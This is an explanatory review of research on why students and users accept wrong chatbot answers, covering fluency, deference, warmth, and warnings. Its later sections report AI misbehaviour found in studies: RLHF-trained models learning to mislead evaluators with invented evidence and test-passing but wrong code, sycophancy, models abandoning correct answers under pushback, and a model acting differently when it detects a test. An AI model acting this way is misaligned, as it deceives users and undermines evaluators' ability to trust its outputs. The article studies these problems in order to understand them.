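*Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (Maus, Kieser and colleagues, 2025) studied secondary-school students who entered the German Physics Olympiad. The students submitted solutions to practice problems, received feedback from GPT-4o, revised their work and received feedback again. The researchers had given the model a detailed list of what a good solution to each problem should contain. Two people checked the feedback for 64 completed problems and still found errors in 13 cases, or 20%.

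After each problem, students could rate how far the feedback "appeared to be factually correct" on a five-point scale. On the first problem, which had the most ratings, 27 students who had received correct feedback gave it an average of 4.3, and nine who had received faulty feedback gave it 4.0. The difference was not statistically significant, though with only nine in one group, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Still, an average of 4.0 shows that most of the nine were not seriously worried about the feedback's accuracy.

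Only two students mentioned errors in their written comments. One had chosen unusual axes, and GPT-4o marked the correct solution as wrong. A student who is sure of their own solution can probably spot that kind of error more easily than a wrong formula they have never seen.

Younger pupils often seem satisfied with poor answers. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) let middle-school pupils in France use ChatGPT freely for science investigations. According to AI for Education's *The AI Confidence Trap*, the study involved 63 pupils and six tasks. Of the answers that experts considered low-quality, the pupils rated 71.4% as clear and useful. Only 22% of the pupils asked any follow-up questions. A low-quality answer can still be accurate, so the 71.4% does not measure the share of errors that pupils missed.

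In *Generative AI as a lab partner* (2024), a study of 19 high-school students in seven lab groups, students also needed to understand the underlying physics before they could judge whether to trust ChatGPT's answers.

Most pupils say they don't always check AI answers. In a survey of 3,700 secondary-school students in Catalonia, published by the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC), 10% always verified AI answers, 24% often did, and the other two-thirds did so sometimes, rarely or never. At university level, Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026) describes a King's College London survey in which the vast majority of students had found problems in AI output but fewer than half regularly checked it, so students who have caught one error may still miss many others.

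### Why the detection rates differ

| Study | Wrong answers | What students were doing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Planted | Learning statistics, with a bonus for reporting problems | About 15% reported |
| Deutsch and Oca | Real, chosen by the researchers | Judging four solutions | 92% rejected |
| Krupp and colleagues | Real | Solving hard problems, with optional ratings | Over a third rated good |
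| Maus and colleagues | Real | Solving problems, then rating the feedback | Rated 4.0, against 4.3 for correct feedback |

When researchers plant errors, they know where each one is and can compare learners who saw the errors with learners who used the same chatbot without them. But the researchers also decide how convincing the errors are. Learners would notice more of them if they were cruder, so the 15% depends partly on what Li and colleagues wrote. Researchers who use real errors don't control how convincing each one is, but if they pick out only a few, as Deutsch and Oca did, they can make the task easier or harder without meaning to.

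Instructions cannot explain the whole difference between 15% and 92%, because Li and colleagues also asked participants to look for problems and paid them to report any they found. But those participants were trying to learn the material at the same time, and many were new to it. The engineering students had no other task, had covered the subject in class, and could work out each short multiple-choice question for themselves. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each matters. The evidence is broadest for prior knowledge, which also helped learners in the maths trial and on two of the three questions in the study by Dahlkemper and colleagues.

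Learners who don't report an error may still have noticed it, especially if reporting takes effort. In the statistics study, they could report one by pressing a button for a bonus, so those who didn't probably saw nothing wrong. The Olympiad students' comments were optional and took more effort, so some students may have had doubts they never wrote down. Ratings on a scale capture such doubts better, but the average may barely change if only a few students notice the error.

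All of these studies used physics, maths, statistics or school science, and none tested outdated answers separately. A student who knows enough physics can find a mistake by recalculating an electric field, but nobody can work out by reasoning alone that an exam board changed its syllabus last month. Even the engineering students' 92% therefore gives no reason to expect students to notice an answer that used to be true.

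## Why readers find wrong answers convincing

Learners notice more errors when they know the subject, but they still miss some. In 2026, communication researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested people who had passed a quiz on *The Lord of the Rings*. A chatbot gave some of them invented answers about the book, and most of that group missed the errors. They presumably knew enough to catch at least some of the errors, so something besides ignorance must have made the answers believable.

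### Fluent wording and a conversational manner

The Radboud researchers tested a chatbot that was either eloquent or curt and gave either correct or hallucinated answers. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated the eloquent chatbot with hallucinated answers as highly as the curt one with correct answers.

Wrong answers may convince readers because they are fluently written. People who explain a subject clearly often know it well, so readers learn to treat clear writing as a sign of knowledge. That habit misleads them with a language model, which writes just as smoothly when it has no information about the subject.

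The fluent, wrong chatbot and the curt, correct one got equal ratings, which suggests only that fluency raised ratings as much as correctness did, not that either raised them much. If readers noticed the errors and marked the chatbot down for them, fluency must have raised ratings a lot to make up the difference. If hardly anyone noticed, correctness had little effect, and fluency could have had little effect too. This is a serious possibility, since most participants missed the errors. Readers may also have marked the curt chatbot down for being unhelpful, without finding its answers any less believable.

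*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment on health advice that tested the effect of a chatbot's manner more directly. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one question from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants who got a highly conversational reply were more likely to find the information credible than those who got a less conversational one.

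Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people normally expect machines to lack intuition and judgement, and that a conversational reply weakens this expectation. Sundar also points out that a reply written for the user's exact question seems tailored to them. This may well be right, but every participant received false information, so the experiment cannot show whether a conversational manner makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones or makes them believe everything a little more. Participants also judged the chatbot after a single exchange on a question they had picked from a list, so they may have cared less about the answer than someone who is ill.

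The effect of wording is also hard to separate from that of length, because a fluent reply is usually longer than a curt one, and long explanations raise readers' confidence even when they add nothing useful.

### Deferring to the assistant

Readers may also adopt an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny, which Shaw and Nave (2026) call "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Surrender differs from "offloading", in which someone uses a calculator for one step of a problem and keeps thinking about the rest. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, the reasoning that an AI system does outside the person's head.

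They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments. Including a small additional online sample, 1,372 people took part. The participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind first. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to find the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents. Ten cents is the tempting answer, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

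In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone in a laboratory and 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chat window solved 71.0% when the model's advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

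Shaw and Nave write that, across all the experiments, correct responding was "over 16 times greater" when the assistant was correct. That figure is an odds ratio. In the first experiment, people were about 2.3 times as likely to solve a puzzle when the advice was right as when it was wrong.

#### Two acceptance rates

The paper reports that people followed wrong advice 79.8% of the time in the first experiment and 73.2% of the time across all three experiments combined. The combined figure includes a group that received rewards and feedback and followed wrong advice only 58% of the time.

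Both rates count only puzzles on which the participant opened the chat. In the first experiment, people did so on 52.8% of the puzzles for which the advice was wrong. They therefore followed it on

0.528 × 0.798 = 42%

of all such puzzles. A headline that people accept wrong answers four times out of five leaves out everyone who never asked.

#### How many answers the advice changed

Many people who followed the assistant's wrong advice would have answered wrongly without it, often with the same answer, so following the advice does not show that it misled them. The wrong advice was always the answer that people tend to reach by themselves, and those working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong.

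The size of this group can be estimated. If an unopened chat window makes no difference, the whole change in accuracy comes from the puzzles on which people opened it. Dividing the change by the share of puzzles on which they did so gives the effect of consulting the assistant:

right advice: (71.0 − 45.8) / 0.544 = +46 points

wrong advice: (31.5 − 45.8) / 0.528 = −27 points

For every 100 puzzles on which people opened the chat and got wrong advice, they followed the advice on 80. They would probably have been wrong on about 53 of those 80 without it. By this estimate, the assistant caused only about 27 of the errors, or about a third of the wrong answers people accepted.

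The effect is still large. Right advice raised the accuracy of people who consulted the assistant to about 93%, which suggests that they would have solved around 47% of those puzzles alone. On that estimate, wrong advice made them miss more than half of the puzzles they would otherwise have solved.

The same problem affects the label "surrender". Shaw and Nave apply it whenever someone opened the chat, received wrong advice and gave the same answer. A participant who thought hard about the bat and ball, reached 10 cents and then saw the assistant agree would count as having surrendered. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the researchers' own business school, goes further and suggests that AI suppresses the feeling that something doesn't add up. This is an inference about what went on in participants' minds, since the reported results concern answers, confidence and use of the chat.

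#### Confidence

Access to the assistant raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. In the first experiment, average confidence was 65.3% among people working alone and 77.0% among those with the chat window. With right and wrong advice equally common, people working alone solved about 46% of the puzzles, and those with the chat window solved about 51%. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore grew from about 20 percentage points to 26.

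Confidence did not fall significantly as a participant received more wrong advice. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after each puzzle, and the average was about the same whether the assistant had been right or wrong. Still, being 10 points more confident went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer, which would raise a 50% chance of being right to 55%.

### Time, rewards and feedback

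Shaw and Nave tested whether people accept wrong answers because they are in a hurry or because they don't care. One experiment, with 485 people, used a time limit, which should make people accept more wrong answers if hurry is a cause. In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The reward should make people accept fewer wrong answers if not caring is a cause.

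The table compares all participants' accuracy without the assistant to the accuracy of those who opened the chat at least twice. The last column covers everyone who opened the chat.

| Condition | Solved without assistant | Solved with right advice | Solved with wrong advice | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 47% | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 33% | 71% | 12% | 72% |
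| No reward or feedback | 42% | 77% | 27% | 80% |
| Reward and feedback | 64% | 85% | 41% | 58% |

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles but hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice. The pooled analysis implies a rate of 80% under time pressure instead of 72%, possibly because it handles timed-out puzzles differently. Haste still explains little here, because people with unlimited time followed wrong advice about three times out of four.

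Rewards and feedback had a clearer effect. People rejected wrong advice 42% of the time instead of 20%. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% instead of 88%), so they had become more selective rather than just more suspicious. Some people who accept wrong answers can therefore spot them when they have a reason to try. But Shaw and Nave always gave the reward and the feedback together, so it is unclear which one mattered. Feedback could have worked simply by showing people that the assistant was often wrong.

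The improvement also looks smaller when each group is compared with its own results without the assistant. Counting all participants, wrong advice lowered accuracy from 42% to 31% in the group without rewards, and from 64% to 46% in the group with them. The loss was about 12 points in the first group and 19 in the second. Motivated people solved more puzzles in every condition, but wrong advice cost them at least as much, because they had more right answers to lose. (Each person solved only one puzzle without the assistant, so the difference between 12 and 19 could be chance.)

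### When deference is reasonable

People use chatbots because chatbots are usually right, so they have a reason to follow the advice. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. Their participants had no warning that the assistant would be wrong half the time, so someone used to an accurate chatbot might sensibly have trusted it, at least on the first few puzzles.

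Their own data show how bad an assistant has to be before access to it does harm. Let r be the share of its advice that is right. In the first experiment, having the assistant would leave accuracy unchanged when

71.0 × r + 31.5 × (1 − r) = 45.8, so r = 0.36

If people behaved the same way with more or less accurate assistants, any assistant that was right more than 36% of the time would raise their average score. One that was right 90% of the time would raise it from 46% to 67%. The threshold is higher for people who do better alone. In the group with rewards and feedback, it was 53%.

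This defence works for the average score but not for confidence, which was too high without the assistant and even higher with it. It also leaves out learning, since a student who copies nine right answers and one wrong one scores 90% on the homework but may be unable to solve any of the exam problems.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to factual questions. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw described the experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday use. People can check a puzzle's answer without outside evidence, as with the mazes in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. They can check few factual claims this way, so they may defer to AI even more on facts.

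On the other hand, the wrong answers in these puzzles are unusually tempting. The closest equivalent among factual errors is a common misconception, which a reader may already believe. But most readers have no belief that would support or contradict an invented figure, such as the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%.

On factual questions, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found 78% agreement with wrong answers, close to the 80% in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. The same caution applies to both figures.

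### Judging by form when the work is heavy

Long or difficult answers give readers more to check. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied how people evaluate such answers. Evaluators assessed replies from several language models in three rounds, without knowing which model wrote each one. The tasks became harder each round, moving from subjects with plenty of available information to subjects with little certainty.

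As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues such as fluent language and orderly structure, and they accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible. They also tended to confuse criteria they were supposed to judge separately, including correctness, relevance, consistency and basis in evidence.

Readers may often find wrong answers convincing because they let an answer's other strengths influence their judgment of its correctness. Suppose that a student asks for the causes of a war and gets a clear, relevant answer in five tidy paragraphs, with one cause invented. If the student forms a single impression of the answer, its relevance and structure will make it seem more correct, even if the student doesn't believe that tidy paragraphs are evidence of truth.

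It is harder to say that the heavier work caused the change, because Oliveira and colleagues changed the tasks and the evaluation forms together, moving from rating scales with many criteria to checklists. The evaluators' judgements might have shifted because of the new form rather than the denser task. The evaluators could also have grown tired, or the models could have changed between rounds, and the researchers designed the study to watch for both.

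Shaw and Nave ran a better-controlled test of a related idea by randomly assigning people to a time limit, and their results give it only partial support. With 30 seconds per puzzle, people were not much more likely to follow wrong advice, but they were less likely to replace it with the right answer. In the pooled analysis, people under the time limit rejected wrong advice and then solved the puzzle in only 6% of cases, about 12 points fewer than without it. They rejected the advice but got the puzzle wrong in 14%. Time pressure seems to have reduced their ability to find the right answer more than their willingness to doubt the advice. However, a 30-second limit on a short puzzle differs from reading a dense page, where a reader may never reach the sentence with the error.

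### Trust, warmth and the decision to check

Some people are much more inclined than others to accept what a chatbot tells them. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants with more trust in AI opened the chat more often and followed wrong advice more often. Each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by about 3.5, enough to raise a 50% chance of following it to about 78%.

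The correlation between trust and accepting errors probably reflects effects in both directions, which the experiment cannot separate. Trust may lead people to accept errors. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so someone who had just caught the assistant in an obvious mistake might well have reported less trust because of it.

People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often. In the pooled data, people who enjoy effortful thinking also followed it less often. This may be because some people accept wrong advice without thinking the problem through. A simpler possible explanation is that people who are good at puzzles already know the answer when they read the advice.

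Users also differ in whether they check answers. *The Decision to Verify*, a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, found that whether they checked an answer depended on their characteristics. Some participants always checked and others never did. People kept relying on the chatbot even though they had fact-checking tools.

An average therefore describes such users poorly. Suppose half of a class always checks the chatbot's answers and catches 80% of its errors, while the other half never checks. The first half accepts 20% of the errors and the second accepts all of them, so the class average is 60%, a rate that fits neither half. If people check out of habit, a dubious answer also gets little more scrutiny than a sound one. Those who never check accept even the errors that would be easy to find.

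The researchers also varied how warm the chatbot was. People agreed more with its incorrect answers when it was warmer. This resembles the result for conversational health advice, although a warm tone is different from a conversational style, since a chatbot can be friendly without engaging closely with the question, or vice versa.

Politeness seems to have the opposite effect. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and varied the chatbot's etiquette. Users of the polite version were less susceptible to its hallucinations. Perhaps people feel freer to disagree with a polite speaker than with a warm one, because disagreeing with a warm speaker feels unfriendly. That is a guess, and the two studies differed in more than tone. Still, their conflicting results are a reason not to assume that every pleasant manner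 causes misplaced trust.

Beliefs about machines can also lower or raise people's trust in a chatbot. Liao and Sundar describe how people may expect a machine to lack human judgement, but people also commonly assume that AI is more objective and accurate than a person. In the statistics study by Li and colleagues, the learners who thought the chatbot knew better were acting on the second belief. A conversational chatbot seems less mechanical but keeps a machine's reputation for getting facts right, so people could trust it for both reasons.

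Some users ask another AI system for a second opinion. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who consulted additional AI sources gave more accurate answers. The extra sources may have helped, but careful people are probably more likely both to consult them and to answer correctly. A second chatbot is also a weaker check than it appears if it learned the same misconception or outdated fact from the same web pages.

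### References as a sign of proof

References can make an answer look checked. Machine Learning for Science (2026) describes tests in which researchers asked chatbots health questions and then asked for ten scientific references. The median completeness score was 40%, and none of the chatbots produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts. The article warns that references "look like proof" and a lay reader who sees a neat list has little reason to doubt the text above it.

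In academic writing, a reference usually means that the author has read the source and that others can look it up. Readers who never look it up are relying on that convention. A chatbot can produce a reference in the same format without having read the source, or when no source exists, and a quick click may not reveal this.

But the test measured the quality of the references, not what readers believed after seeing them. An experiment on trust would have to show people the same wrong answer with and without references, and record who opened them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* comes close to this. Its participants relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot supplied sources, which goes against the warning. Sources can evidently help people who use them, even if a list that nobody opens makes an answer seem more credible than it should.

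Liao and Sundar's experiment shows a similar split. Some participants could click a button to see whether evidence supported the chatbot's reply, and nearly half of them did. Only those who clicked came to trust the chatbot less.

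## How users' approval shapes the models

Readers' preference for fluent, agreeable answers also affects what chatbots write, because developers use people's ratings in post-training. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters approve of answers that only look right, RLHF trains the model to produce more of them.

### From ratings to behaviour

RLHF starts with people reading two answers to the same question and choosing the better one. Developers still use such choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers.

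Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score r. In a common version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If raters choose answer A with probability p, the score difference that fits their choices (A's score minus the other answer's) is ln(p/(1 − p)).

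Finally, the chatbot answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces human raters here because paying people to judge every answer would cost too much. Its only information about truth comes from the raters' choices, so it also learns to reward the kinds of errors they miss.

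Suppose that when two answers are equally correct, 75% of raters choose the one that sounds more confident. When two answers sound equally confident but one is wrong, raters notice the error 20% of the time and otherwise pick at random. They therefore choose the right answer 20% + 40% = 60% of the time. Sounding confident is then worth ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 points, and being right is worth ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. If the two effects simply add up, the reward model gives these scores:

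| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Right and confident | 1.50 |
| Wrong and confident | 1.10 |
| Right and cautious | 0.41 |
| Wrong and cautious | 0 |

Raters score a confident wrong answer higher than a cautious right one. A chatbot also gains from being right, but only if it has learned the fact, while it can earn the 1.10 points for confidence on every question, including those it can't answer. Raters would have to notice half of the errors before being right counted for as much as sounding sure, and even then sounding sure would still raise its rating. Outdated answers could score higher still, since a rater who remembers the old fact may reject the current one.

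People can also prefer a chatbot that argues for something false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants rated GPT-4o more positively when it promoted conspiracy theories than when it debunked them, and their trust in AI also rose more. The model was much less able to increase belief in the theories when it was told to use only accurate information.

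### More approval, no more accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real evaluators. The study used two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote Python programs.

Thirty-five experienced readers and ten engineering and computer science students judged answers the models gave before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task. They did not know which version had produced each answer, and they earned more for correct judgements. The readers had 3 minutes per answer and the students had 10.

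For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. They trained one on votes from ChatbotArena, a public site where users compare two models' answers, and the other on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
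|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ChatbotArena votes | +9.4 points | 47% | 70% |
| Reading, specialised judgements | +6.0 points | 41% | 65% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 30% | 48% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. On the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points and the evaluators' error rate rose by 14.4, so nearly all the extra approval must have gone to wrong programs.

Changes in the answers, rather than carelessness, explain this. The readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds instead of 540). Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other within the same answer. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, such as statistics about the benefits of open-access publishing, was more convincing.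 The programming model wrote more tangled code that still passed the few tests the students tried. In one case, its program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the program the model wrote before RLHF.

When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from what the training rewarded, not from using reinforcement learning.

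The models are old, and three minutes is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens closely. Wen and colleagues also had too few ratings of programs to train on, so they instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, imitating how the students checked code. We can therefore infer little about today's chatbots from the size of the effect. The cause probably still matters, because raters still don't have time to check everything. Liang and colleagues found a related effect in 2025, when training on ratings made models more indifferent to truth.

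### Agreement and warmth

Training on approval can also produce sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or pleases the user at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) recounts that OpenAI blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said this had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that such behavioural problems should block future launches (quoted in Willison, 2025). This is better evidence about a leading product than an experiment on small models, although it relies on the company's own diagnosis.

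Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate, even without user ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), based at Oxford, studied five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained the five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

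The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, well below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when they stated a wrong belief, for example that London is the capital of France.

The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so further training alone does not explain the harm. The warm models' shorter replies do not explain it either, since a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

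The models learned from rewritten examples, so the study does not show that human ratings cause the same loss of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, and that raters may reward warmth over correctness. Developers could easily miss the problem, because all but one of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. People in *The Decision to Verify* agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers when it was warm, so warmth may both cause errors and make users more likely to accept them.

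### Novices with an agreeable chatbot

Bo and colleagues tested how sycophancy affects students' work. They asked 24 undergraduates to fix two machine-learning programs, each with four planted mistakes, in 10 to 15 minutes per program. Each student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a corrective one for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same notes about the student's misconceptions, but only the agreeable one was told to be sycophantic.

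Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. The 5% gain was not significantly different from zero. Students asked both chatbots for help in much the same way and relied on them to a similar degree, but the agreeable one confirmed their mistaken ideas, and they spent more time acting on bad advice. One student said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

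Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice the sycophancy. Twelve saw no difference between the chatbots, and five noticed only differences such as formatting, tone or depth of explanation. Some blamed the poorer replies on their own questions. The students felt that the corrective chatbot had given them more alternative ideas and that their program had improved more, but their ratings of the two chatbots' helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly.

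A developer who used those ratings as a reward would have had little reason to prefer the corrective chatbot, even though students did far better with it. Correcting people can even lower a chatbot's ratings. One student rejected a correct diagnosis from the corrective chatbot and still believed it was wrong afterwards, so they rated the chatbot's reliability as low.

The study was small, and results varied widely between students. The researchers deliberately made one chatbot sycophantic and gave both chatbots help from a model that had seen the solutions. The gap between 49% and 5% therefore shows how much harm strong sycophancy can do, but it doesn't measure the harm an ordinary chatbot does.

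### Giving way to a mistaken user

A chatbot may also abandon a right answer when the user disputes it. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) describes a test in which researchers repeated false statements to seven models in long conversations and argued with increasing force. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more susceptible on obscure topics, where they presumably had less training text. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement.

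DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, mainly because it gave sarcastic replies that the researchers could not interpret reliably, so its ranking means little. Marvin Slepian, the senior researcher, said the same weaknesses went unfixed throughout the three-year study. But the newest of the seven models dates from early 2025, so the results cannot show whether current models have them.

Four of the models, including GPT-4o, corrected all their errors when given a second chance. GPT-4o did much worse in *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, where researchers challenged four chatbots' answers to 237 exam questions over three rounds. The first column below is calculated from the other three.

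| Chatbot | Right at first | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 205 | 43 | 10 | 172 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 192 | 38 | 17 | 171 |
| GPT-4o | 166 | 41 | 18 | 143 |
| Sider Fusion | 142 | 27 | 25 | 140 |

Every chatbot gave up between a fifth and a quarter of its right answers and ended with fewer than it started with. GPT-4o corrected only 18 of its 71 wrong answers. The wrong exam answers may have been harder to correct than the Arizona errors, many of which could have come from the false statements in the conversation.

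A model can agree with a false claim even when it has the information to reject it. In a study at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), models produced true and false statements about topics such as films, then checked them in a separate conversation. The researchers next presented each model with its own false statements, for example by saying how much they loved a scene that did not exist. They wrote in The Laconia Daily Sun that models sometimes accepted a claim they had already identified as false. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* reports that agreement with the false claim rose by 28 percent after a follow-up nudge.

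*When Helpfulness Backfires* found the same kind of failure with medicines. Researchers asked models to write misinformation that treated a brand-name drug and its generic equivalent as different medicines. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, even though they could match the names almost perfectly. When the prompt said they could refuse, GPT-4 rejected 32 requests and GPT-4o rejected 31, so they evidently had the knowledge to object.

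### Rewarding accuracy as well as approval

Human feedback has also reduced errors. A study published in Nature in September 2024 found that larger, more refined models were more accurate, largely because of methods such as RLHF, according to Library Learning Space. But these models also avoided fewer questions, so when they didn't answer correctly, they more often gave a wrong answer instead of avoiding the question. Like the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, this is evidence that the models are less cautious, but not necessarily that they make more errors.

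Developers can also combine ratings with rewards for accuracy, for example by having a fact-checking model compare an answer's claims with sources and deduct points for false ones. If the fact-checking model catches 80% of errors in the example above and deducts 2 points for each, the average score of a confident wrong answer falls from 1.10 to −0.50, well below the 0.41 for a cautious right one. But the chatbot is still rewarded for any error the fact-checking model misses, which could include an outdated claim checked against an old page.

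Meta's refusal training for Llama 3 is one change of this kind. The net score Anthropic reports only measures models, and does not by itself show that the company penalises wrong answers during training.

### What developers report about sycophancy

In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported significant advances in reducing sycophancy and hallucinations. In June 2026, Anthropic described both as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. It added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, in which a chatbot is too discouraging.

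The results for Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, are more mixed. Anthropic found it "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed standing instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. These instructions usually come from the company that builds a product on the model rather than from a user who argues, but the user still gets the false answer. But Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to invent inputs or to say it had finished a task when it had not.

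Models may behave differently when they detect a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed as a result. The audit's scores could therefore be too favourable, but the 43% figure does not show that they are.

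In an analysis quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found it in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Most of the conversations probably concerned advice more than checkable facts, so the figures do not measure how often Claude would agree with a student's mistake in a homework question.

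## Whether warnings, stated uncertainty and training help users notice

Better post-training can reduce a chatbot's errors, but users still have to notice the ones that remain. The right kind of help depends on why they miss them. A general warning should help if people forget that chatbots can be wrong. If they remember but can't tell which answers to doubt, marking the doubtful ones should help more. Search should help people who lack the facts, and lessons should help those who don't know how to question an answer.

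A good remedy makes people reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones.

### General warnings

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a warning based on the one ChatGPT displayed in 2023. They had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general questions, one correct, one subtly wrong and one obviously wrong. In one example, the colour white became pale violet in the subtle version and neon green in the obvious one. Each of 419 people in the United States rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half of them, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

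| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly wrong | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obviously wrong | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered the ratings of wrong answers without changing those of correct ones, but the effect was small. The share of subtly wrong answers that people rated as inaccurate rose from 25% to 32%, and the share of obviously wrong ones from 48% to 57%. The warning helped each person identify about one more of the twelve wrong answers they saw, and they still missed more than half. People who saw the warning also liked and shared wrong answers as often as those who didn't.

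The study's conditions made the warning more likely to help, since two-thirds of the answers were wrong and participants had to rate the accuracy of every one. The warning did not indicate which answers were wrong, so participants must have known enough to spot some errors once they were more alert. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that a warning may be less helpful to people who know less.

A German experiment from October 2023 seems to contradict this result. Researchers showed 508 adults a conversation in which a fictitious chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. About half first read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its information.

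However, all of the information in the German experiment was correct, so it can't show whether the disclaimer would have helped people spot a false answer. It does suggest that the disclaimer did not make people doubt a correct one, which counts in its favour. The warning in the American experiment had no effect on correct answers either.

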